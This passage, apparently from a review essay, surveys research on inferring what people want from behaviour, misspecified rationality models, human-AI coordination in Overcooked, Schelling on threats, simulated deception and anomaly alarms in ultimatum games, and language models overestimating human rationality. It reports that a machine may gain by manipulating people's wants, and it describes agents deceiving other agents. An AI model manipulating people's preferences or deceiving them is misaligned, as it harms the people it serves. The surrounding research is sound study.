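More observation would normally help us choose between these explanations. For example, we could watch what Alice does when she knows both branches are open. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation has limits. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what a person wants, and a *planner* p, which contains all of the person's skill, biases and weaknesses and turns any set of wants into a policy. The pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows.

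Even if the observer knows Alice's policy π completely, and so can predict what she would do in every possible situation, many different pairs of values and decision-making process still fit that policy.

| How Alice plans | What Alice wants |
|---|---|
| She pursues her aims but gives in to nearby temptations | To eat at the café |
| She always picks the best action | To do exactly what she does at each moment |
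| She always picks the worst action | To do anything except what she does |
| She acts by reflex, whatever she wants | Nothing |
| She works against her own aims, with lapses near the shop | Not to eat at the café |

The second row is the utility function that Shah wrote for the twitching robot. The third row reverses both parts of the second, and the last reverses both parts of the first. All five pairs make identical predictions, so no further observation of Alice's behaviour could rule any of them out. But a machine built to give Alice what she wants would behave very differently depending on which pair it used. Armstrong and Mindermann also used an earlier theorem to show that, without further assumptions, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour is at least half the largest loss possible.

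Scientists usually deal with competing explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest, and we might expect this to eliminate the strange rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. They argued as follows:

1. Running any correct planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
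2. The reflex consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore all wants. The perfect maximiser and minimiser also need only a few lines besides the policy. All three are therefore about as simple as a correct pair can be.
3. A sensible account of Alice also has to specify how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants, which takes extra information.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible account from its opposite.

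Armstrong and Mindermann supported the third step with evidence about how complicated human biases are, but they did not prove it. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include such details and also settle disputed questions, such as which choices between gambles are rational.

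Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Alice takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limited their result to languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as picking the largest number in a list. They found that penalising slow programs didn't solve the problem. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but this would exclude only the simplest strange pairs, because in others the complexity could be split in whatever proportion met the rule.

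Simplicity was useful when Orseau and colleagues compared agents with devices, because different goals and habits led to different predicted moves. Here, simplicity has to be used to choose between accounts that make exactly the same predictions.

### Assumptions that would help

People judge what others want every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They called these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake.

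In their example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. If she wants money, she has concluded from the cards that she will probably win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though they give her opposite goals.

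If Alice were a program, we could inspect her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would help only if we knew what her internal variables stood for, which is much harder to find out for a human brain. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agreed that this would work in practice, but pointed out that we would already be making assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

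Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, proposed that a machine could assume a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who wanted the opposite of what we think, and always acted to get as little of it as possible, would also plan consistently. The machine must also either assume that she is fairly good at getting what she wants or be told what she wants in some of the tasks.

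Assuming that Alice is perfectly competent doesn't rule out the second row of the table, in which she wants to do exactly what she does. Shah and colleagues excluded this possibility in their experiments by letting rewards depend only on where a person ends up, not on which action she takes. MacDermott and colleagues applied the same restriction when they measured goal-directedness. The restriction seems reasonable for someone looking for lunch, but it would be wrong for a woman who takes the long way round because she enjoys walking.

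Assuming rationality can be especially harmful when the observer also influences the person. Suppose a company shows people manipulative advertisements and then treats their purchases as evidence that they wanted the product. The purchases could mean that the advertisements changed what people wanted and they pursued it rationally, or that their wants stayed the same and the advertisements stopped them from acting on them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine may have a reason to manipulate people even if it considers the first explanation very unlikely, because the new wants may be so much easier to satisfy that manipulation raises its expected reward.

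### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

The impossibility result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan. But an observer usually has a roughly correct model, such as one with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Hong and colleagues studied how much a small error in such a model can distort the inferred reward.

They measured the model's error by how much log probability it loses, on average, compared with the person's true policy, and proved that this error can be as small as we like while the inferred reward is badly wrong. Their example works like a dimmer switch that can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. An observer wants to find a woman's favourite setting, θ, and assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational. This is almost true, but if her favourite is close to 0, she hugely overvalues a tiny range of settings next to 1. The range is so narrow that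 it hardly affects her behaviour on average. But if the observer sees her choose only once, and she chooses 1, it will infer that θ is about 1 when it is really about 0.

Hong and colleagues noted how contrived this is, because her quirk has to occur at exactly the setting the observer happened to see. They then looked for a condition that would rule such cases out, and used *log-concavity*. Imagine plotting the log probability of an action against θ. The curve must bend downward everywhere, by at least some amount c. In that case,

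E[(inferred θ − true θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The left side is the squared error in the reward, averaged over the data the person might produce. Halving the error in the model also halves the upper bound on this average.

Log-concavity means roughly that as θ increases, an action that has begun to lose its appeal doesn't become attractive again. For example, raising the value of chocolate shouldn't make a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple maze in which this natural-sounding condition fails. Going up is the best move when a reward is worth between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, because the move leads toward different things in the two ranges where it is best.

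They also calculated the limit for particular biases, and it can be very loose. In their mazes there are five possible moves, the goal is worth 3 and the true discount factor is 0.98. If a person's factor is 0.97, the formula guarantees only that the error in the model is at most 500 nats. That is too large to be reassuring, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

In the mazes, a simulated person could head past lava to the goal or settle for a reward of 1 that was easier to reach. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Hong and colleagues made the person underestimate this risk or care too little about the future, while the observer assumed neither bias. They then repeated the test in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The simulated players misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning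 the game, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. In all these tests, small errors in the observer's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilful play would misjudge the landing pad's position. As the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the observer's model, its estimate steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the better model came from a network trained to copy those same players. The observer also had only one number to infer, and no other reward function could have explained the data equally well.

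### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate asked for stronger guarantees and reached more pessimistic conclusions. In 2023, they assumed unlimited data and asked which people an observer could misjudge and still infer the right reward function. A modest requirement is that the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and a stricter one is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

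| What the observer assumes | When it still finds the best policies | When it still ranks every policy correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Never, if the assumption is wrong | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | Under a condition that has no simple description | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

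The Boltzmann model can handle almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action remains the most common one in every situation. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because she usually goes into the doughnut shop when she reaches the door, even though walking on would be better by her own values. Watching her for longer would only make the observer more confident that she prefers doughnuts.

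None of these models guarantees that an observer who is wrong about the person's discount factor, or about what she believes her actions will do, will identify even the best policies. The 2023 analysis treated any difference from the true reward function as a failure, so it left open whether a small mistake would cause only a small error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that it might cause a large one. The paper measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. An observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

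An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a reward function that predicts a person's behaviour correctly but is harmful when used to plan for her. Suppose a woman doesn't mind whether she joins a club. An observer who assumes that her discount factor is 0.9 could infer that she gains 900 by joining, then loses 100 at every step as a member, or 1,000 at the step when she leaves. At that factor, the discounted losses come to exactly 900 however long she stays, so they cancel the gain and the observer's predictions don't change. But if her factor is really 0.95, the losses from staying for ever come to 1,900. A robot that used the inferred reward function to plan for her at the correct rate would keep her out of the club. A smaller error in the discount factor can do just as much harm if the invented gains and losses are larger.

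Small errors in observing behaviour can also be serious. If the man with the fruit bowl values an apple 0.01 more than a pear, and β = 1, he takes the apple 50.25% of the time. If he values the pear 0.01 more, he takes the apple 49.75% of the time. An observer who is wrong about his behaviour by half a percentage point could therefore get his preference backwards. The man would hardly care which fruit he got, but a machine that only maximises the inferred reward would pursue pears as consistently as if he loved them. The observer can't avoid this problem by considering only large rewards, because large rewards can cancel each other out, as they did at the club.

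Skalse and Abate criticised Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between reward functions by squared differences. Doubling every reward can produce a large error by this measure, even though it leaves a person's preferences unchanged. Two functions with tiny values can also be almost identical by this measure while ranking everything in opposite orders. They also objected that Hong and colleagues had assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, and had left open how often log-concavity holds.

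These objections matter less in the experiments with mazes and *Lunar Lander*, where the unknown was a single number with a clear meaning. The observer couldn't invent a club with cancelling payments, because it considered only different values for the goal or different positions for the pad. Skalse and Abate accepted that narrowing the possible reward functions can remove some of their negative results, so the two sets of findings are compatible. An imperfect model can give useful answers when the observer already knows roughly what kind of thing a person wants, but may not otherwise. The difficulty is narrowing the possible reward functions without excluding the correct one.

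The observer can be wrong about things other than the person's psychology. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites research showing that misjudging which options someone had can be catastrophic. For example, if Alice doesn't go to a noodle bar because it is closed, an observer who thinks it is open will conclude that she doesn't like noodles.

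### Learning the bias from data

A more accurate model of the person could replace the assumption of rationality, but a model that assumes the wrong bias can also lead to absurd conclusions. Shah and colleagues described a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. An observer that explained everything by hyperbolic discounting might decide that she enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

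Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. They simulated twelve people who each moved around small mazes with seven rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others discounted future rewards hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or underestimated or overestimated their chance of slipping. Half of the twelve also made random mistakes. In one method, the researchers first trained the network to plan like a person on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. In a second method, they had no known rewards, so they started with a network that modelled a perfect planner and adjusted that model and the estimated rewards together.

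The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn if it used the inferred rewards. The last column comes from a program that assumed people plan rationally and calculated plans exactly rather than approximating them with a neural network.

| Simulated person | Network assuming perfect choice | Network assuming Boltzmann choice | Network trained on known rewards | Network adjusted from a perfect planner | Exact rational planner |
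|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| The same discounter with random mistakes | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| No bias, only random mistakes | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model. But Shah and colleagues were disappointed, because they judged that the loss from using a network instead of exact calculation far outweighed this benefit. The exact planner did better even with the hyperbolic discounter, whom it wrongly assumed was rational. One reason is that the observer often needs only to find the best square in the maze, and a biased person who eventually gets there shows which square it is. But the exact planner's results varied widely among the six people who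 made random mistakes, from 9% for two of them to 92% for another, so using it on real people would be risky.

The researchers also tested whether each method could predict a person's moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. They included a version of the second method that didn't start from a perfect planner. When the person was a perfect planner, this version predicted 72% of moves, the most of any method, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 3% of the maximum. The exact rational planner predicted 26% of moves, and acting on its inferred rewards earned 98%. Low accuracy is partly to be expected, because several moves are often equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that an observer could predict someone perfectly without knowing anything about what she wants, and the best predictor in this experiment came close to that.

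Both successful methods rely on strong assumptions. The first requires many situations in which we already know what a person wants, and the second assumes she is nearly rational. Both also assume she has the same biases in every task. Shah and colleagues doubted that this is true of real people, because people often have special rules of thumb for particular kinds of problem.

### Using a known bias

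A person's mistakes can reveal more about what they want than perfect choices would, if the observer knows exactly how the person departs from rationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) demonstrated this with simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They could not have used real people, because nobody could have checked the inferred wants against the truth.

The simplest case involves random mistakes. Suppose we know the man with the fruit bowl is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If he takes the apple 73% of the time, he values it 1 unit more than the pear, and if he takes it 99% of the time, the difference is about 4.6 units. If he were a perfect maximiser, he would take the apple every time in both cases, and we could never find out how much he prefers it.

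Short-sightedness can similarly help an observer infer what a person wants. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging in traffic and varied how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged as before. The observer had to infer which of four possible sets of preferences the driver had. Treating these as equally likely would give a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Observing the driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced the loss only to 1.383, while observing the one who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.690.

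In random decision problems with ten states, seven of the eight biases that Chan and colleagues tested made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour at some strength. The exception was a version of prospect theory. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the biases made behaviour less informative.

The observer gains from a person's bias only if it knows about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than its opinion before it had seen anything. In one maze, a small reward lay close to the person and a larger one lay beyond the few steps she could plan ahead, so she went to the small one. The observer assumed she had considered both, and concluded that the further reward couldn't be much more valuable.

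In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Observers who knew that a person was short-sighted also did better, even if they confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor. These results give some support to modelling familiar biases, even crudely. They don't show how to recognise which bias a real person has, and most people have several at once.

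Chan and colleagues suggested training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, so that they reveal more about their preferences. This might suit a factory, where a robot could learn from deliberate demonstrations, but it wouldn't help a machine that learns from what people do in everyday life.

Methods from 2025 and 2026, such as attention-aware inverse planning and Kim and colleagues' model of changing foresight, estimate particular limits on people's planning. Kim and colleagues judged their model by how well it predicted people's next actions. But Shah and colleagues' experiment shows that a method can predict actions well while the rewards it infers are almost worthless. To test whether a method recovers what people want, researchers need situations in which they already know what people want. Hong and colleagues, for example, knew where their ten *Lunar Lander*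 players were trying to land.

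## What happens when a partner or opponent is credited with too much or too little rationality?

In rock-paper-scissors, a perfectly rational player chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and your opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If you credit him with perfect rationality and play the equilibrium strategy, you will average 0 a round, because that strategy does equally well against any opponent. If you treat him as a mechanism that favours rock and always play paper, you will win half the rounds, lose a quarter of them and average 0.25 a round.

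But if he notices what you are doing, he can switch to scissors, and you will lose 1 every round. You would gain about 2.5 from ten rounds of exploiting him, then lose 3 in just three rounds of scissors. If p is the probability that he has already caught on, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25(1 − p) − p per round, which is above 0 only when p is below 0.2. Underestimating him can therefore leave you worse off than if you had ignored his habits, while overestimating him means you miss a chance to profit from them.

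Many people have habits that an opponent could exploit. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) found that the result of the last round of rock-paper-scissors significantly affected the next move of 36 out of 90 people. They also compared people with six language models from 2024 and 2025, using a version of the game with slightly different payoffs. Each played against two simple programs. One repeated its move after a win and switched after a loss to the move that beats its last one. The other repeated its move after a loss and switched after a win to the move that its last one beats. People finished an average of 6 points ahead of the first program and 25 ahead of the second. The language models finished 15 points ahead of the first but 16 behind the second, although equilibrium play would have broken even on average.

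One possible explanation is that the models predicted that winners would repeat their last move, as people often do. If the second program has just won with paper, someone who expects paper again will play scissors, but the program will play rock and win again. The same prediction is correct for the first program. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the models attributed the wrong habit to the second program, not too much or too little rationality.

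### Planning for a perfect partner

Overestimating an opponent is fairly safe when one player's loss is the other's gain, because the opponent's mistakes can only help you. Overestimating a partner is much riskier. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, an AI player chooses the branch where it is sure of at least 3 points, and gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the branch where a perfect partner would help it earn 8 points for both of them, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

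Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked* to study this in a less artificial setting. Laidlaw and Dragan later used the game to test their Boltzmann model of habits. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Some of the five kitchens were so cramped that the cooks kept bumping into each other, while in others they had to divide the work sensibly.

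The researchers compared three ways of preparing an agent for a human partner:

- Some agents learned by trial and error with copies of themselves, or in a group of three similar agents.
- A planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, then made a new plan after seeing what its partner had done.
- Other agents learned by trial and error, or planned, with a network that imitated people.

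Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the recordings in half, and trained one imitator on each half. The agents practised with one imitator, and the researchers tested them with the other, which stood in for a new person.

Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. The agent that had practised with an imitator did much better with the stand-in, and came closer to the score of an agent that had practised with the stand-in itself. The joint planner also did well with a copy of itself and badly with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues thought much of this drop came from the planner expecting its partner to move with perfect efficiency, when human play is much slower.

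Using a model of a person didn't always solve the problem. When the researchers gave a planner the first imitator as its model and tested the planner with the second, the pair often repeated the same movements until time ran out. The researchers had removed all randomness from both cooks' choices to keep the planning manageable, so neither would break the loop by chance.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of trained agent (trained with copies of itself, in a group, or with an imitator). The agent trained with an imitator scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant, though smaller than in the simulations. In some kitchens, people scored significantly higher with this agent than with another person.

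Carroll and colleagues left 41 games out of this analysis, including many in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they put the uncooperative games back, the agent's lead over agents trained in groups was still significant, but its lead over agents trained with copies of themselves fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

People can also make up for an agent's wrong expectations. In the most cramped kitchen, some agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when someone was in the way, so people learned to move aside. The imitators couldn't adapt, which may explain why the agents' weaknesses showed up more clearly in simulation.

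### Too rational or just too specific?

Some of these failures arose because the agents had learned one good way of working together and expected their partners to know it too. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained with copies usually expected everyone to move in one set direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, during a particular part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, an agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while its partner filled the bottom one. Walking the other way or using the bottom pot isn't irrational, so the joint planner is a clearer case of overestimating a partner's rationality. It expected better movements than people could make.

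Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. An imitator behaves more erratically than a well-trained agent, so practising with one might help by exposing an agent to more situations, even if the imitator didn't resemble a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested that training one agent in many different kitchens might teach it more general ways of coordinating.

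Later research has supported that suggestion. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained six agents across a wide range of randomly generated kitchens, without human data. They saved copies from early, middle and late in each agent's training to serve as partners of different ability. A new agent then practised with all these partners in many kitchens. It also learned to predict what would happen next, which required it to anticipate its partner's actions.

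Zhang and colleagues tested this agent and five other AI partners with 73 people in two kitchens. It scored significantly higher than each of the others, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, although four of the others had trained in them.

The agent also seemed to adjust its estimate of its partner's ability. In one situation, when its AI partner was well trained, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to bring another. When the partner was poorly trained, it tended to take the onion to a pot that needed only one more, so that they would finish at least one soup. When the agent played with people, Zhang and colleagues could read an estimate of each person's skill from its internal state, and this estimate loosely matched their self-reported experience with the game.

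### How much of the gap remains?

It is hard to say how much of the gap such methods have closed, because researchers compare their agents with different baselines. One baseline, used in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), is the average score with an expert human partner, which was 3.25 in the ring-shaped kitchen. When 25 people played there with four AI partners, only the partner trained to handle several conventions beat that score (p = 0.045). This is a good result, but it comes from a small sample and one kitchen, which the agent had trained in.

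*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested its agents with 40 people and found that teams of a person and an agent generally still scored lower than teams of two agents. The paper attributes this to differences in how much experience people had with *Overcooked*. Even a perfect AI partner could not close the gap entirely, because some of it comes from people playing slowly or making mistakes.

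A high team score also doesn't prove that the agent works well with people, because an agent that is good enough at the task can score well even if it predicts its partner badly. In a study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the agent could do most of the cooking alone. People delivered a growing share of the dishes over repeated games, but the team's score stayed about the same.

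### Threatening something that cannot respond

A threat depends on the other party's rationality even more directly than teamwork does, because it works only by changing what they expect to happen. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) asked what kind of rationality a person needs before a threat can deter him. The person has to hear the threat over other distractions, believe it, compare the punishment with what he would gain, and have enough self-control to act on the comparison. If he meets each of these four conditions nine times in ten, independently of the others, a threat will work on him only about 66% of the time.

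Schelling observed that threats often fail to control "madmen, like small children". He compared the difficulty of restraining Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, with that of using threats to stop a small child from hurting a dog, or a small dog from hurting a child.

A threat can do little harm to the person making it if it succeeds, because nobody has to carry it out, but great harm if it fails. Schelling gave the example of drivers who use their cars to threaten each other with a collision. Suppose two cars are approaching a crossing, and for each driver going first is worth 1, giving way is worth 0 and a collision is worth −100. One driver speeds up to show that he won't stop. If the other driver gives way with probability r, the threat is worth r − 100(1 − r), which is better than giving way only if r is above about 0.99. If there is a 2% chance that the other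 driver is looking at her phone, or that her car is driving itself and hasn't detected him, the threat is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so he would do better to give way.

Carrying out a threat against something that cannot respond usually achieves nothing, and Schelling noted that a punishment can hurt a parent as much as the child. He compared threatening a child to a rich country threatening to withhold aid unless a poor country's weak and disorganised government adopts sound economic policies. If that government cannot get its ministries to act together, withholding the aid will do harm without changing the policies.

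A threat can also provoke what it was supposed to prevent. A man who sees you raise a stick can work out that he will be safe if he stays back, but a frightened dog may bite. Even a rational opponent will be deterred only if he believes that he will be left alone if he complies. Schelling warned that if a country threatens all-out retaliation for any offence, an enemy who decides to defy it has every reason to begin with an all-out attack.

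Promises have the same limitation. A reward can influence someone only if he understands what he must do to earn it and can do it.

### Why it can pay to seem unresponsive

If threats don't work on an agent, a rational opponent has no reason to make them. A driver whose brakes have obviously failed gets to go first at a crossing, because the other drivers can see that he can't be made to stop. Schelling concluded that being rational, and being known to be rational, can be a disadvantage in a conflict.

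He listed ways people could protect themselves from extortion by making themselves unable to comply. They could drug themselves, go somewhere remote, have their assets legally frozen or break the hand they use to sign cheques. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The law makes sense if it persuades pirates that nobody will pay, though it may seem cruel to their victims. The secret ballot offers similar protection because voters can't prove how they voted, so anyone who threatens them can't know whether they complied.

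Schelling had also heard that patients in mental hospitals often cultivated attitudes, deliberately or by instinct, that made them harder to discipline. Someone who doesn't seem to care about hurting himself is hard to threaten and can make alarming threats of his own. Schelling acknowledged that this account was second-hand, so it is more useful as an illustration of the strategy than as evidence about patients.

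Seeming unresponsive helps an agent only if the other side notices in time and is rational enough to give way. If neither driver at the crossing can stop, they will crash. An agent that can gain by being a mechanism can also gain by pretending to be one, and an observer may not be able to tell the difference.

### Pretending to be a mechanism

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ℵ-IPOMDP alarm, shows how such a pretence can work in a simulated repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in tenths. They split the money as offered if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses.

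The receiver considered only simple senders that don't model anyone else. Some of these raised their offers after a refusal and lowered them after an acceptance, within limits. With such a sender, the receiver did best to keep refusing until the offers stopped improving. Another sender picked its offers at random from 0 to 1, with equal probability, whatever the receiver did, so refusing them loses money. A receiver that accepts everything from this sender can expect 6 units over the game, while one that refuses anything below half can expect only about 4.9.

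Alon and colleagues then introduced a sender that could predict how this receiver reasons. It began with a fairly generous offer, which the simple senders that react to refusals would almost never make. If those senders are Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 and initially expect the receiver to accept anything, they would open with an offer of half only 0.4% of the time, compared with 9% for the random sender. If the receiver initially considers the random sender and two kinds of reactive sender equally likely, one such offer raises its probability that the sender is random from 33% to about 91%.

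The receiver now thought refusing was pointless, so the sender sharply reduced its offers. A random sender can make any offer, so even a very low one didn't rule out a random sender. The receiver still thought the sender was probably random, and the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected. The sender could choose what pattern of behaviour to show because the receiver treated that pattern as fixed rather than strategic.

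The same problem affects an observer who infers what people want from what they choose. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models a seller who watches which fruit a buyer walks to, then sets prices for her next purchase. Suppose an apple is worth 7 to her and an orange 3, minus 6 for the walk to the apple or 4 for the walk to the orange. If she takes the apple, she gains 1. The seller concludes that she likes apples and charges 7 for an apple and 3 for an orange, so she gains nothing from her second purchase and her total stays at 1. If she takes the orange instead, she loses 1. The seller then charges 6 for an orange and 4 for an apple, so she buys an apple and gains 3, for a total of 2.

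The seller in this example assumes that the buyer is rational but unaware of being watched. The simulations have the same structure as level-k reasoning. A more sophisticated seller allowed for the buyer's awareness and gave less weight to the buyer's first choice. A still more sophisticated buyer then looked for any remaining way to mislead the seller.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent can protect itself against deception it doesn't understand. In the ultimatum game, Alon and colleagues gave the receiver an alarm with two checks. The first tested whether the offers varied as much as they should. The receiver simulated many games with each kind of sender it knew about, then used an ordinary file-compression program to compress each simulated series of offers and the real one. A long run of low offers compresses much more than a random series. The second check compared the receiver's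 total earnings with what it would normally expect from each kind of sender.

If the sender's behaviour failed these checks for every kind of sender, the receiver refused all further offers. Refusing cost the receiver money too, but the manipulative sender could predict the refusal and had to avoid triggering it. It therefore made more varied offers and kept less of the money. With strict settings, the sender that demanded the most for itself preferred not to play. The receiver benefited from committing itself to an automatic response, as Schelling's theory would suggest.

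Strict settings also caused false alarms. A truly random sender sometimes made an unusual series of offers by chance, and the receiver then punished a mechanism that could not respond. Stricter settings therefore protected the receiver from manipulation but reduced its earnings from random senders.

### Seeing strategy where there is none

Thinking too deeply about other people can lead to unjustified suspicion. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the example of a friend who doesn't wave back when you wave to her in the street. Perhaps she didn't see you, perhaps she saw you and decided to ignore you, or perhaps she followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. Each explanation credits her with more thought about you than the last, and all three predict that she won't wave.

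Their simulations again used the ultimatum game. A receiver that modelled how a sender might manipulate it could defend itself. But it assumed that any non-random sender was modelling its beliefs. When it met a simple sender that only reacted to the receiver's last response, it mistook honest behaviour for a hidden strategy, overreacted and earned less.

Random behaviour can also look planned. A random sender has about a 15% chance of offering at least half in the first round and no more than 0.2 in the second, and a manipulative sender might begin the same way.

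Alon and colleagues suggested that paranoia may come from applying strategic reasoning to people who aren't being strategic, rather than from an inability to understand other minds. Their simulations show that this could produce suspicion and losses, but not that it causes paranoia in patients. The receiver's problem came partly from the narrow range of senders it considered. A receiver that allowed for every lower level of reasoning, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, could still suspect a trick, but each ordinary response from a simple sender would give it a reason to doubt that suspicion.

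## Do language models overestimate how rational people are?

A company might ask a language model how customers will respond to an offer, or let it negotiate with them. Either task requires assumptions about how rational people are. The model learns these during training instead of being given a search budget or a value of β, so researchers have to infer them from its predictions and choices.

### Predicting which gamble people will take

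In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict how people choose between gambles. A typical problem offers a choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 such problems, and for each they knew how often a group of at least 15 people had picked each option.

They counted the option with the higher expected value (average payout) as the rational choice. This is stricter than expected-utility maximisation, because someone who values each extra dollar less than the last can rationally prefer a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $11.

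The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before predicting what a participant would choose. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Whose answers | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
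| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o came close to predicting that everyone always chooses the option with the higher expected value. Such a model would predict that the woman who pays £2 for a 1% chance of £100 would keep her money.

Some of the gap between the models and people comes from asking the models to predict a single choice. If 70% of people choose an option, the best prediction for any one person is that option, so a model can correctly name it every time. But Liu and colleagues also asked what share of people would choose each option, and those predictions followed expected value only slightly less closely.

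GPT-4o did pick up some of the ways people depart from maximising expected value. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, whereas always predicting the option with the higher expected value would have given 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to those people had actually made.

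When the models answered without reasoning first, they didn't overestimate people's rationality in the same way. Their answers' correlations with expected value fell to between 0.18 and 0.41, below people's own. But they didn't model people any better. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were best described as sometimes taking probabilities into account and sometimes ignoring them, so that a 1% chance counted as much as a 99% chance.

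Liu and colleagues suggested that models may overestimate human rationality because they learn from books and articles, where editors have removed the mistakes. They didn't test this explanation.

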